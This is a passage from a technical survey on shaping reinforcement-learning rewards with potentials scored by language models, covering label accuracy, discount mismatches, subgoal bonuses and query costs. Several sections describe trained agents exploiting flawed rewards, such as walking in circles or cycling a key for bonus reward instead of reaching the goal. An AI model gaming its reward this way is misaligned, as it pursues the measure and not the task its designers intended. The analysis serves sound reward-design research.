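The labels came from two fairly small open models, each of which fits on a single graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. Ovis2, with 16 billion parameters, labelled Meta-World, and Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion, labelled Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen full of distracting objects. RL-VLM-F uses a second query to extract the label from the model's description, but here one query produces both the description and the label.

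Episodes lasted 500 steps in Meta-World and 280 in Franka Kitchen. The agent received a reward of 1 for every step the object was in its goal position and 0 otherwise. Müller and Kudenko compared VLM-PBRS with this sparse reward alone, a hand-made dense reward, and RL-VLM-F added to the sparse reward, running each method five times. The table shows how the shaped agents performed and how well the models labelled 10,000 ordered pairs per task, excluding answers of "no difference".

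| Task | Model | Second image chosen (%) | Correct labels (%) | VLM-PBRS compared with sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | Ovis2 | 81 | 59.4 | Better, and faster than dense reward |
| Open a window | Ovis2 | 94 | 54.7 | Better |
| Open a drawer | Ovis2 | 94 | 47.7 | Slightly better |
| Open a door | Ovis2 | 89 | 48.5 | Slightly better |
| Open a microwave | Qwen3-VL | 42 | 75.3 | Better |
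| Turn on a burner | Qwen3-VL | 43 | 70.2 | Better |
| Switch on a light | Qwen3-VL | 60 | 60.4 | Better |

On the button and window tasks, all shaped runs moved quickly towards the best policy within 200,000 steps. Learning in the kitchen was slower and less reliable even though the labels were more accurate, probably because the robot there is much harder to control. Label accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how learning compares between environments.

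RL-VLM-F did about as well as VLM-PBRS on the window and the microwave but interfered with learning on the button, the burner and the light switch. Both methods used the same kind of network and labels, so this comparison isolates the effect of potential-based shaping fairly well.

The comparisons with sparse and dense rewards are less controlled because the replay buffers differed in size. Agents with VLM-PBRS and RL-VLM-F kept their latest 200,000 transitions, whereas agents with sparse or dense rewards kept up to 1,000,000. A smaller buffer contains more recent experience, which could help or harm learning, so some of the difference in results may not be due to shaping.

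### Useful labels at 55 per cent accuracy

Labels with an accuracy of 54.7 per cent could help an agent open a window because of how the errors were distributed. The test presented every pair of images in both orders. If the model picks the second image both times, it is right once and wrong once, whatever the images show. Of the 10,000 comparisons, 100 paired an image with itself and had no right choice. Always picking the second image would have given correct labels for half of the other 9,900, or 4,950.

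The model gave about 5,470 correct labels on the window task. Each pair it ranked correctly in both orders adds one to the 4,950, and each pair it ranked wrongly in both orders subtracts one, so the correctly ranked pairs outnumbered the wrongly ranked ones by about 520. A consistent verdict, meaning one that holds in both orders, requires choosing the first image once. The model chose the first image only 639 times, so there were at most 639 consistent verdicts, and at least 90 per cent of them were right. The same calculation gives at least 76 per cent for the button. For the drawer and the door, the consistent verdicts were wrong more often than right, which fits the weak results on those tasks.

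During training, the program draws each pair in random order, so the position bias cancels on average and the consistent verdicts determine which score is higher. The remaining drawback is a flatter potential. If 55 per cent of the labels for a pair favour the better image, the best gap between the scores is log(0.55/0.45) = 0.2. After the sigmoid and the factor of 0.9, the potentials differ by only about 0.045.

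Müller and Kudenko also tried a loss based on the absolute error, which earlier work had found more robust to random label noise, but it made little difference. They tested 5, 10, 20 and 40 labels per batch on the four Meta-World tasks. Five labels gave the worst results on every task, while the other three settings performed about equally well, so the number of labels no longer seemed to be the main limit beyond ten per batch. More labels would probably not help with the drawer or the door, where even the consistent verdicts were mostly wrong.

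### Why completely wrong labels seemed to help

Müller and Kudenko isolated the effect of label accuracy by using an artificial judge, a program that labelled images of a robot opening a door. It chose the image in which the door was closer to its target position or, if the door positions matched, the image in which the gripper was closer to the handle. The program then flipped each label with a fixed probability, giving accuracies from 0 to 100 per cent. More accurate labels generally led to faster learning, and better-than-chance labels began to improve learning at 60 per cent accuracy.

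Agents trained with the learned potential started slowly when most labels were wrong, but they eventually outperformed agents with the sparse reward at every label accuracy, including zero. A potential trained on reversed labels steers the agent away from the goal, so guidance can't explain the improvement at zero accuracy.

Müller and Kudenko's explanation, that the shaping made exploration more efficient, is plausible. With γ = 0.99, staying in a state with a potential of 0.45 reduces the reward by 0.0045 per step, so actions the agent has tried may start to look slightly worse than untried ones. The program also retrains the potential every 4,000 steps, which could push the agent into new areas. But the evidence on uninformative potentials is mixed. In Devlin and Kudenko's experiments, random potentials helped agents coordinate in one game but slowed learning in a maze.

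The size of the replay buffer is another possible explanation. An agent's first successes make up a larger share of a buffer of 200,000 transitions than of one with 1,000,000, so the agent learns from them more often. Running the sparse-reward agent with the smaller buffer would show how much this matters. Luck may also contribute, because the result of a sparse-reward run depends on whether the agent happens to open the door, and the average of such runs varies a lot.

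The wrong labels didn't prevent learning because the task's own reward outweighs the shaping once the agent has found it. An agent that opens the door after 50 steps and keeps it open collects a discounted reward of about 60. The potential is never above 0.9, so shaping can change an episode's return by at most about 0.9. A reversed potential would have much more influence in a task that gives a single reward of 1 for success, so a designer shouldn't expect learning to tolerate wrong labels as well there.

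### What the network smooths over and what it copies

Training a network partly averages out scattered errors in its labels, which is probably why the network trained by Lin and colleagues ranked pairs more accurately than the language model did. The network can also score, without delay, states that the language model was never given, while a partly filled cache would have no scores for them.

Systematic errors in the language model's judgements don't cancel out, so the network learns them. Llama 2 tended to prefer longer messages in NetHack, and Motif's network learned the same preference. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey of progress models that labels from a model pass on its biases and errors. A designer might notice suspiciously high scores for long captions in a cached table and correct them, but the same bias is harder to find and correct in a network, where it is spread across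 millions of weights.

A network can also learn a misleading pattern from correct labels. Suppose the key is on the left side of the grid, the door is on the right, and all the training states come from successful episodes. The agent then has the key in nearly every state on the right side, so a network could rank these states correctly by looking only at the agent's position. When an agent without the key walks to the right, its potential would rise from 0.114 to 0.510, and it would earn 0.95 × 0.510 − 0.114 = 0.371 without making progress. It would lose this reward on the way back, so the best policy stays the same, but the agent would waste time near a door it can't open.

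Developers of robot systems report similar problems. *RARM* (2026) notes that progress models can give high rewards to states that look right but are physically wrong. For example, a gripper that has closed just in front of a handle may look much like one that is holding it. According to *Event2Reward* (2026), a model may also predict rising progress while the robot is stuck or undoing its work. To address this, the paper trains its model on failed and clumsy attempts as well as successful ones, using a dataset drawn from about 100,000 recordings of real robots. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) observes that progress scores may stay high after a robot has made a wrong move, so it scores the move itself. This avoids the problem, but scores for moves define a potential only if they sum to zero around every loop of states.

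### Testing the network before and during training

Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs is the quickest check. It's best to report it separately for pairs that are close together in the task and pairs that are far apart, because a network can reach a high overall accuracy on distant pairs alone and still give no useful guidance from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues did this for the vision-language model in RL-VLM-F by sorting image pairs into ten groups according to their true difference in progress, and found that accuracy generally rose with the difference.

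Some held-out pairs should also differ in only one important fact, such as whether the agent has the key when it is on the same square in both states. These pairs would show whether the network judges progress by position alone. If the network takes a description of the goal as input, as PixL2R does, the designer can also change the goal and check that the scores change with it.

A second check is to plot the potential along whole episodes. Wang and colleagues did this for successful episodes on three robot tasks. RL-VLM-F's network followed the true progress better than the network trained on scores, but its curve was noisy and had many dips. Dips can mislead an agent. If the potential along the right path is 0.40, 0.36 and 0.45, then with γ = 0.99 the agent loses 0.044 on the first step and gains 0.086 on the second. An agent that turns back at the dip never receives the gain. A few small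 dips are usually tolerable, but a deep one at the same point in every episode can keep the agent from getting past that point.

This check needs failed episodes as well as successful ones, because progress and elapsed time rise together in successful episodes. Zhang and colleagues point out that tests on successful episodes alone can't show whether a model tracks progress or only elapsed time. *SRPO* (2025) tested its progress reward on 30 successful and 20 failed attempts at each of five tasks with a real robot. The designer of the key-and-door task could record an agent that picks up the key, wanders and then drops it. The potential should jump from 0.114 to 0.510 when the agent picks up the key, stay there while it wanders and fall back to 0.114 when it drops the key. If the potential climbs while the agent wanders, or stays high after the key is gone, the training data probably lack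 failed episodes.

The third check covers states the agent rarely visits, where the network has the least data. The program can sort these states by potential and show the designer the highest and lowest. Klissarov and colleagues inspected Motif's network similarly, by ranking held-out messages, and noticed the preference for long ones. Training three networks from different random starting points also helps. If they give a state potentials of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, none of them has learned much about it. Agreement is weaker evidence that they have learned the right potential, because all three learn the same biases from the same labels.

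The designer should repeat these checks during training, since the agent will reach states that nobody sampled at the start. When the network's output for a state looks wrong, the program can ask the language model about that state. If the model's answer is sensible, the network needs more examples like it, which the program can add when training the next version of the potential. If the model makes the same mistake as the network, the designer has to change the caption or the question instead.

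## Adding the difference instead of the score

Once every state has a fixed potential, from a table or a frozen network, the program needs only one more line of code to add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task's reward. Small changes to that line, such as leaving out γ, can change which policy is optimal. Several published systems contain such changes, some of them deliberate.

### The same scores used in two ways

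In the key-and-door task, the potentials are 0.114 for A (no key), 0.510 for B (key held), 0.756 for C (door open) and 0 for G (the goal). Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and γ = 0.95. The table compares the shaped reward with a raw bonus, which gives the agent the score of whichever state it enters.

| Move | Task reward | Plus the difference | Plus the raw bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key (A to B) | 0 | 0.371 | 0.510 |
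| Open the door (B to C) | 0 | 0.208 | 0.756 |
| Reach the goal (C to G) | 1 | 0.244 | 1 |
| Drop the key (B to A) | 0 | −0.402 | 0.114 |
| Wait in C for one step | 0 | −0.038 | 0.756 |

With the difference, the direct route has a return of

0.3705 + 0.95 × 0.2082 + 0.9025 × 0.244 = 0.7885

which is exactly 0.9025 − Φ(A). Dropping the key and picking it up again costs 0.402 − 0.95 × 0.371 = 0.050. It also delays everything that follows by two steps, which brings the total loss to 0.093. The same detour costs 0.093 in the original task, so shaping has left the comparison between the two plans untouched.

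With the raw bonus, an agent that stands in C forever earns 0.756/(1 − 0.95) = 15.1, while stepping to the goal earns 1. Even waiting in A, before making any progress, is worth 2.28, compared with 2.13 for the direct route including its bonuses. Shrinking the bonus makes the goal worth more than standing still only if the bonus per step falls below 1 − γ, which is 0.05 here and 0.01 for the common setting γ = 0.99.

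In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for small grid tasks. One function, for an 8-by-8 grid with a key and a door, gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal in only about 5 per cent of episodes. They used γ = 0.99, so 0.02 per step adds up to a discounted total of 2 in the long run. An agent that spends a third of its steps turning still collects 1.33, while reaching the goal gives at most 1.

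The usual symptom is a high reward with a low success rate. Wang, Tang and colleagues' program raises an alarm when the average reward exceeds 0.5 and fewer than 20 per cent of episodes succeed. But the alarm isn't reliable. In a three-run test on another grid task, removing it raised the success rate from 71 to 100 per cent, probably because false alarms had led the language model to rewrite working functions.

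Rewarding each milestone only once per episode stops the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but Wang, Tang and colleagues note that such a bonus can still change which route the agent prefers. Suppose the grid had a second, unlocked route to the goal that took three steps, while the route that fetched the key first took five. Without a bonus, the shorter route is worth 0.9025 and the longer one 0.8145. A single bonus of 0.3 for picking up the key on the first step raises the value of the longer route to 1.11.

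Such bonuses had uneven effects in their experiments. On the 8-by-8 grid, functions that Haiku wrote in one attempt raised the average success rate from 2 to 58 per cent over ten runs. On a grid where the agent has to avoid lava, similar functions lowered it from 64 to 38 per cent. That drop could mean that the optimal policy had changed, or only that the agent learned more slowly within the fixed 3,000 episodes.

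### The code and a test for it

In pseudocode, one episode of training with the difference looks like this:

```
phi = phi0 = potential(s)          # s is the starting state
repeat until the episode ends:
    s2, r, terminated, truncated = env.step(action)
    phi2 = 0 if terminated else potential(s2)
    reward = r + gamma * phi2 - phi
    learner.store(s, action, reward, s2, terminated)
    log(r, reward, phi2)
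    s, phi = s2, phi2
```

When the agent leaves a state, the last line reuses the potential computed on arrival. If an episode stops at a time limit, the final state keeps its potential because this learner bootstraps from that state.

A unit test can then check the telescoping identity on logged episodes:

```
def test_shaping(episode, gamma):
    total = 0
    for t, step in enumerate(episode.steps):
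        total += gamma**t * (step.reward - step.r)
    T = len(episode.steps)
    last = episode.steps[-1].phi2
    assert abs(total - (gamma**T * last - episode.phi0)) < 1e-6
    if episode.terminated:
        assert last == 0
```

For the direct route, `total` should be −0.114. The second assertion is necessary because the first one passes no matter what potential the terminal state has. If the program stores rewards as 32-bit numbers, the tolerance may need to be looser, such as 0.0001, to allow for rounding errors.

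The test should take `gamma` from the learner's settings, because a value copied from the shaping code would hide a mismatch between the two. It should also use the reward the learner receives, after any clipping or normalisation.

At least one test episode should contain a setback. If a programmer replaces negative rewards with zero to avoid discouraging the agent, the test still passes on the direct route, where all three rewards are positive. But in an episode that runs A, B, A, B, C, G, the loss of 0.402 for dropping the key disappears, and `total` is 0.268 instead of −0.114. An agent trained on these rewards could pick up and drop the key forever for a return of 3.8, far more than the 0.79 for reaching the goal. The agent that learned to ride a bicycle in circles was trained on a reward with the same flaw.

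Training programs often plot the undiscounted sum of rewards per episode, and the shaping terms do not cancel in that sum. An agent that waits in C for 100 steps appears to lose 3.8, although its discounted loss can never exceed 0.756. Plotting the task's own reward separately shows whether the agent is improving.

### A discount that does not match

The identity fails if the shaping term and the learner use different discount factors. Let δ be the factor in the shaping term and γ the one the learner uses. A state s_t in the middle of an episode adds γᵗ⁻¹δΦ(s_t) on arrival and subtracts γᵗΦ(s_t) on departure, which leaves

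γᵗ⁻¹(δ − γ)Φ(s_t)

If δ is larger than γ, the agent still receives a small raw bonus for every state along the way. If δ is smaller, the agent receives a penalty that grows as it progresses.

This can happen by accident when a training library has its own default discount. Suppose the shaping code uses a discount of 0.95 and the learner uses 0.99, and the key-and-door grid is so large that the goal is 50 steps away once the door is open. The agent loses about 0.03 for each step it spends in C. Walking to the goal has a return of −0.72 and waiting in A forever has a return of −0.57, so waiting is the optimal policy.

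Leaving out the factor, so that the shaping term is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), is the same as setting δ = 1. Waiting then carries no penalty, which matters when the next step is risky. Suppose the last step from C reaches the goal 70 per cent of the time and a fatal tile otherwise. In the original task, trying is worth 0.7 and waiting 0. With the correct shaping term, trying is worth 0.7 − 0.756 = −0.056 and waiting forever −0.756, so trying is still better by 0.7. With the undiscounted difference, trying is still worth −0.056 but waiting is worth 0, so the agent should never try.

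Lin and colleagues use the undiscounted difference with a learner whose discount factor is 0.99. They also use it in place of the environment's reward, where the correct form would be useless. If the shaping terms cancelled completely and there were no other reward, every policy would have the same return, −Φ(s₀), and the agent would have nothing to learn. The part that fails to cancel supplies the whole objective. For an episode that never ends, the return is

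−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The brackets contain the return that a raw bonus would give. A raw bonus stops when the episode ends, so the agent gains by putting off the goal. The undiscounted difference counts the final state as if the agent stayed in it forever, so reaching a high-scoring goal early is worthwhile. This may be one reason differences usually worked better than raw bonuses in the grid experiments. Because the final state counts this way, the goal has to keep its high score in this setup, whereas in ordinary shaping its potential has to be zero.

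Policy invariance offers no protection here because there is no original reward to preserve, so a wrong score can permanently change what the agent learns. Lin and colleagues report that agents could exploit both kinds of reward unless the program subtracted a penalty at each step. In a three-run test with accurate scores, discounting the reward by a factor of 0.99 per step also worked well for the differences and removed the need to tune a penalty.

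### Keeping progress in the return

The mismatch can also be deliberate. Zhao and colleagues use their milestone potentials to train language models that act as agents in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. Their shaping term has γ = 0.99, but they add up the rewards with a smaller factor, β = γρ, where ρ = 0.95 and β is therefore 0.9405. By the formula for mismatched discounts, the state k steps ahead leaves

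γ(1 − ρ)βᵏ⁻¹Φ(x_k)

in the return, which is 0.0495 times the potential for the next state and less for later ones. They write x for a state because it includes the agent's record of recent steps.

The purpose is to reward early, lasting progress. In an example from Zhao and colleagues with γ = 1, one attempt has potentials of 1, 1 and 1 in its next three states, and another has 0, 0 and 1. Exact shaping would give both the same total. With ρ = 0.95, the first attempt receives 1 − ρ² = 0.0975 more than the second. A third attempt, with potentials of 1, 0 and 1, loses its progress and recovers it, and receives ρ(1 − ρ) = 0.0475 less than the first.

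It makes sense to want this because the learning algorithm builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the agent attempt the same task several times and reinforces the actions from attempts that did better than the group's average. GRPO has no critic and updates only once an episode's full outcome is available. As with other policy-gradient methods, exact shaping lowers the full return by the same Φ(x_t) whichever action the agent took, so the potential can't help such a learner tell a good action from a bad one. Exact shaping helps learners that update their estimates after each step, because they can use the reward for picking up the key before the episode ends.

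The leftover potentials can change which of two plans looks better when their chances of success are similar, but they cannot make a certain failure look better than a certain success. In these experiments, success gives a reward of 10 and episodes stop after 30 actions. The potentials of all later states together add at most 0.99 to the return, while success on the last action, discounted back to the first, still adds 10 × β²⁹ = 1.7. The smaller discount factor changes the task even without potentials. With γ = 0.99, success on the last action would add 7.5, so the agent now has a much stronger reason to succeed quickly.

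Zhao and colleagues depart further by normalising the returns. They collect the returns of every step in eight attempts at the same task, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. If all eight attempts fail, ordinary GRPO has no learning signal because the outcomes are equal. With potentials in the return, the steps still differ, and the division scales even tiny differences up to a standard deviation of 1. The judging model's scores then determine the entire update. This lets the agent learn from tasks it cannot yet solve, but a misjudged milestone in such a group can carry as much weight as a real success in another group.

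The table shows the percentage of test tasks that the trained agents solved, averaged over three runs.

| Agent's model | ALFWorld, outcome only | ALFWorld, with potentials | ScienceWorld, outcome only | ScienceWorld, with potentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9 | 60.5 | 51.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7 | 72.1 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4 | 53.6 | 43.0 | 46.1 |

The gains range from 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points and average 5.1. Since all six go in the same direction, the method as a whole very probably helps, although the ALFWorld test has only 134 games and any single gain there could be luck. It's harder to tell which part of the method helps, because it adds potentials to outcome-only GRPO, gives each action separate credit and shortens the horizon, all at once. Zhao and colleagues did not vary ρ, so we can't tell from the experiment whether leaving the potentials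 in the return was better than letting them cancel. They acknowledge that for ρ between 0 and 1 their objective is not the classical policy-invariant one.

### A subgoal that changes between the two terms

Hounwanou and colleagues set out to keep the guarantee. Their language model scores progress towards the current subgoal g, and the shaping term is

γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

The paper's central proposition is that, for any bounded Φ, every optimal policy of the shaped task is also optimal in the original task. This holds however the program moves from one subgoal to the next, as long as the rule for switching depends only on the state and the subgoal.

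The proof fails where the subgoal changes, because the terms do not telescope there. If the agent completes g on arriving in state s at step k, and the next subgoal is g′, the move into s contributes γᵏΦ(s, g) and the move out contributes −γᵏΦ(s, g′). What remains is

γᵏ[Φ(s, g) − Φ(s, g′)]

This is the bonus that the agent keeps for finishing a subgoal.

A small example contradicts the proposition. Suppose the plan begins with a pointless subgoal, touching a wall. The agent can do this on its first step, but it lengthens the trip to the goal from three steps to five. At the wall, the old subgoal scores 1 and the new one 0.2. The direct route returns 0.9025. The detour returns 0.8145 from the goal and 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 from the change of subgoal, or 1.57 in all. The same starting potential is subtracted from both routes, so the optimal policy in the shaped task is to touch the wall first.

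Replanning could let the agent collect the bonus more than once. If the agent drops the key, a revised plan may again begin with "pick up the key". Suppose that in A, "open the door" scores 0.1 and "pick up the key" scores 0.5. The agent loses 0.4 when the old subgoal returns and gains 0.8 when it completes that subgoal again, a net gain of 0.4 per round before discounting.

The repair, as with cached scores, is to use the new subgoal for the new state:

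γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

The terms then cancel, and the direct route in the wall example wins again.

This repair has an unwelcome side effect on guidance. Suppose the agent is halfway through "pick up the key", with a score of 0.5, and its next move completes the subgoal. The new subgoal, "open the door", starts at 0.2, so the shaping term is 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.31, and the agent receives a penalty for succeeding. The designer can avoid this by counting the subgoals already completed. With three subgoals in the plan, the potential could be

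Φ(s, g) = (subgoals completed + score for g) / 3

The potential then rises from 0.5/3 = 0.167 to 1.2/3 = 0.4, and the same move earns 0.213. This converts the subgoal score back into a score for the whole task.

Hounwanou and colleagues also checked their proposition numerically on a three-state task. Moving forward twice gives a reward of 1 on the second move, while staying gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to the start. They tried four potentials, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the reward, and the same policy was best each time. But the task has no subgoals, so this check could not have revealed the fault.

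It also does not address the problem of nonzero terminal potentials. The proposition allows a potential of −3 in every state, including the terminal one, but in this task staying forever would then have a return of 2, compared with 1.47 for moving forward twice. Their system would not produce this potential, because it uses only scores between 0 and 1 multiplied by a positive constant.

Hounwanou and colleagues ran their only training experiment without shaping. Shaping would have required about two model calls per step, which would have taken weeks on their processors. They trained for 30,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with a key and a door, a task they say usually takes about 500,000. Ordinary PPO solved 28.1 per cent of the final episodes and the agent with subgoals solved 9.3 per cent, but with three runs each the margins of error overlap widely. They present the experiment as a test of whether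 the software runs and make no claim about performance. The program never marked any subgoal as complete, so the leftover bonus would not have appeared even with shaping turned on.

### Giving up the guarantee on purpose

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest argument for relaxing policy invariance. The paper studies web agents, which carry out tasks such as finding a setting on a website. It argues that exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical in such complex environments because nobody knows the true potentials, and that practical methods give up guaranteed policy invariance in exchange for signals that are easier to learn from.

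Their training system, MiRA, has Gemini 2.5 Pro list the subgoals of each task. A checker marks when the agent completes each one, and the program fills in progress labels between these points. If a task has three subgoals and the agent completes the first two at steps 2 and 4, step 3 gets a label of 0.5. After the last recorded completion, the labels rise evenly to 1 at the end of the episode. A network P learns to predict these labels from the agent's past actions and the current page, and the agent receives

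α[P(s′) − P(s)]

on top of its reward of 1 for success, with α = 0.3. The constant α is harmless, since multiplying a potential by a fixed number gives another potential. The missing γ is a departure, and so is the continued training of P while the agent learns. The paper's appendix proves policy invariance only for a fixed potential with the discount factor in place.

A less obvious departure lies in the value network V, which learns the chance of success from the task's own reward alone. In exact shaping, a trained critic cancels out the potentials. In MiRA, one of the two estimates of an action's quality that the program averages is

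r + α[P(s′) − P(s)] + γV(s′) − V(s)

and nothing in V offsets the potentials. Suppose the agent has opened the wrong page. Going back raises its chance of success by 0.05 but lowers the predicted progress by 0.2. Ignoring discounting, this estimate comes to 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.2 = −0.01, so it counts against a sensible correction.

After training with MiRA, an agent based on the open model Gemma 3 12B solved 43.0 per cent of the 165 tasks in the WebArena-Lite benchmark. Without the progress network, it levelled off at about 35 per cent. This is good evidence that progress rewards helped, but little evidence on whether dropping the guarantee helped, because Wang, Gooding and colleagues did not test a version with exact shaping.

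Their argument from unknown potentials is weak, since the theorem holds for any potential, right or wrong, and multiplying by γ is trivial. A better argument for relaxing the guarantee is that a learner that relies on full returns, such as GRPO, gets no information about its actions from exact shaping. Another is that the reward may be unreliable, which makes preserving its best policy less valuable. In MiRA's training, a language model judges whether the agent has succeeded, and Wang, Gooding and colleagues found that it often accepted the right final page without checking the details of the answer.

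The subgoals were also imperfect. In a validation set, 79 per cent of the episodes that completed every subgoal were successes, but only 60 per cent of successes had completed every subgoal. A permanent bonus for each subgoal would therefore have put the other 40 per cent of successes at a disadvantage. The share of subgoals completed was a better measure. Given one successful and one failed episode, the successful one had completed the larger share about 84 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Scores of this quality are useful for guiding an agent but a poor basis for deciding which policy is best.

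A designer who relaxes the guarantee can still limit the damage. If the only departure is the missing γ, and the potentials lie between 0 and 1, the leftover terms can shift the comparison between two policies by at most α. With α = 0.3 and a reward of 1, and ignoring discounting, the agent might at worst accept a success rate up to 30 percentage points lower in return for states that score better. Wang, Gooding and colleagues chose α by trying values from 0.1 to 0.8 and comparing success rates on separate validation tasks, which is safer than comparing total rewards. They also suggest, but have not tested, fading out the progress reward during training. The agent would then finish training on the task's own reward and could unlearn habits that only the bonus had rewarded, provided it still explores enough to find something better.

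## What each choice costs in queries

Once the potentials exist, calculating γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) takes almost no compute. Obtaining them can take from one language-model call to tens of thousands, depending on what the program requests and whether it stores the answers.

### A formula for each design

Let T be the number of environment steps in training, N the number of abstract states, and k the number of times the program repeats each question.

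Over T steps, a program that stores no scores needs 2T calls, because it must score both s and s′ at every step. If it reuses the score for s′ as the score for s at the next step, it needs T calls, plus one for the first state of each episode. The runs of Hounwanou and colleagues lasted 30,000 steps, so they would need 60,000 calls without reuse, or 30,000 plus one per episode with it. Their software can also query the model at every step about whether the agent has completed its subgoal, which would add 30,000 calls.

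The other designs use queries about states instead of steps, so the number of queries doesn't grow with the length of training. The table uses N = 100 and k = 5. M is the number of pairs used to train a potential network, and C is the number of different contexts, or captions, that the model places on a list of milestones.

| Design | Calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score both states at every step | 2T | 60,000 |
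| Score each state on arrival and reuse the score | T | 30,000 |
| Score every abstract state | N·k | 500 |
| Compare all pairs of abstract states | k·N(N − 1)/2 | 24,750 |
| Sort the abstract states by comparisons | about k·N·log₂N | 3,300 |
| Train a network on M = 5,000 pairs | M·k | 25,000 |
| Write one list of milestones, then place C = 100 contexts | 1 + C | 101 |

The first two costs recur with every training run. The others arise once, however many runs use the potential.

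For scores, k can be 1 if the model's interface returns token probabilities, which reduces the 500 calls to 100. For comparisons, k should be even so that the program can show each pair equally often in each order. With k = 6, comparing all pairs takes 29,700 calls.

Sorting takes fewer queries than comparing all pairs because it infers some answers from others. If B ranks above A and C above B, a good sorting algorithm never compares A and C. It compares every two neighbours in the final order, so the program can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to the answers, though each score is then based on fewer answers. With six states or fewer, the formula for sorting gives no fewer queries than comparing all pairs. The three non-terminal states of the key-and-door task form only three pairs, which take 15 calls at k = 5.

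### From calls to hours

Zheng and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B on one A100 GPU to label about 810,000 game messages in 19 to 20 hours, or 11 to 12 per second. Hounwanou and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5 14B on CPUs, where 92 calls took 1.32 hours, or 52 seconds each. Qwen had a different task, writing plans that averaged 46 tokens, but much of the gap in speed comes from the hardware.

At these speeds, the 500 calls for direct scores take 43 seconds on the graphics processor and 7 hours on the ordinary processors. Comparing all pairs takes 36 minutes on the graphics processor and 15 days on the others. Scoring both states at every step takes an hour and a half and 36 days, respectively, for a single run.

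The faster figure depends on having many requests ready at once. A single environment that pauses for every score sends one request at a time and leaves most of the GPU idle. Even at full speed, scoring all 2 billion steps in a run of ONI, Zheng and colleagues' system, would have taken five and a half years.

Larger models are slower. For Motif, Llama 2 70B compared 500,000 pairs of messages, and Zheng and colleagues note that this kind of labelling can take several days of GPU time. If that means three days on one GPU, the model compared about two pairs per second, and at that speed 24,750 comparisons would take about three and a half hours.

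For a model that charges by the token, the cost is

calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose each comparison has 200 input tokens, and prices are $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. With one-token answers, 24,750 comparisons cost about $5. If the model writes 300 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the same comparisons cost about $42. Reasoning can therefore affect the cost more than the choice between four and six votes.

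### What published systems spent

The table compares the budgets of four projects from earlier sections. The figures are for one potential or one training run, except in the last row, which covers three runs.

| Work | Model | Queries | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, one query per pair | Four models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4 | 2,500 to 6,000 per grid task, 1,000 per control task | Before training |
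| Lin and colleagues, five queries per pair | Mixtral | 9,000 and 11,000 for two grids, 5,000 per control task | Before training |
| Müller and Kudenko | Ovis2 16B or Qwen3-VL 8B | About 5,000 | During 1 million steps |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | About 810,000 | During 2 billion steps |
| Hounwanou and colleagues | Qwen-2.5 14B | 92 for plans, none for shaping | During 90,000 steps |

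Müller and Kudenko allowed up to 20,000 labels, but no run reached that limit. Measuring the accuracy of the labels took another 10,000 comparisons per task, twice as many as training the potential. A designer can do this check with a few hundred pairs.

ONI made by far the most queries, but only about 0.4 per thousand training steps, compared with 5 for Müller and Kudenko.

Most of Hounwanou and colleagues' 92 calls were scheduled revisions of the plan, one every 1,000 steps. They had switched off revisions triggered by failures, which they warn could make the number of calls in an episode grow with its length. The number of calls per episode is worth logging, because a fault in the completion check could otherwise trigger thousands of them unnoticed.

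### Sorting with answers that are sometimes wrong

Computer scientists have studied how many comparisons sorting takes when some answers are wrong. In the simplest model, each answer is wrong with the same probability p, independently of all others, and the program may repeat a question. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, proved that for large N the number of comparisons needed to find the right order almost certainly is

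[1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))] · N log₂N

where I(p) = 1 + p log₂p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the information in one answer, measured in bits. The first term arises because an ordering of N items contains about N log₂N bits of information, and each noisy answer supplies only I(p) of them. The second is the cost of confirming that every two neighbours are in the right order.

For 100 states, the formula gives these rough totals:

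| Accuracy of one answer | Factor in front of N log₂N | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 660 |
| 99% | 1.24 | 830 |
| 90% | 2.28 | 1,500 |
| 76% | 6.04 | 4,000 |
| 60% | 43.0 | 28,500 |

At 90 per cent accuracy, sorting with five votes per question takes 3,300 calls, and the best possible algorithm needs less than half as many. Part of the saving comes from varying how many times the program asks each question. Gu and Xu describe a rule for a single pair that amounts to repeating the question until one side leads by a fixed number of votes. At the same accuracy, with a required lead of three, the program asks 3.7 times on average and is wrong in 0.14 per cent of cases, compared with 0.86 per cent if it always takes five votes.

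If the model has no preference between two states, reaching a lead of three still takes only nine votes on average, but the winner is random. The program should therefore set a limit, such as eight votes, and record a tie if neither state leads by three by then. Stopping at a lead of three works best when the designer needs only the order of the states, because a 3–0 result gives little information about how far apart they are.

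### Where language models break the assumptions

Sorting takes more queries than a language model's average accuracy on random pairs suggests, because sorting has to compare every pair of states that are adjacent in the ranking, and the model is least accurate on those pairs.

A model may also give the same wrong answer every time. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) studies the extreme case, in which repeating a question always returns the same answer. No algorithm can then reliably find the exact order. An algorithm can at best guarantee that the most misplaced item is off by a number of places proportional to log N, and that the total error is proportional to N. The paper's algorithm achieves this in time proportional to N log N if fewer than a quarter of the answers are wrong.

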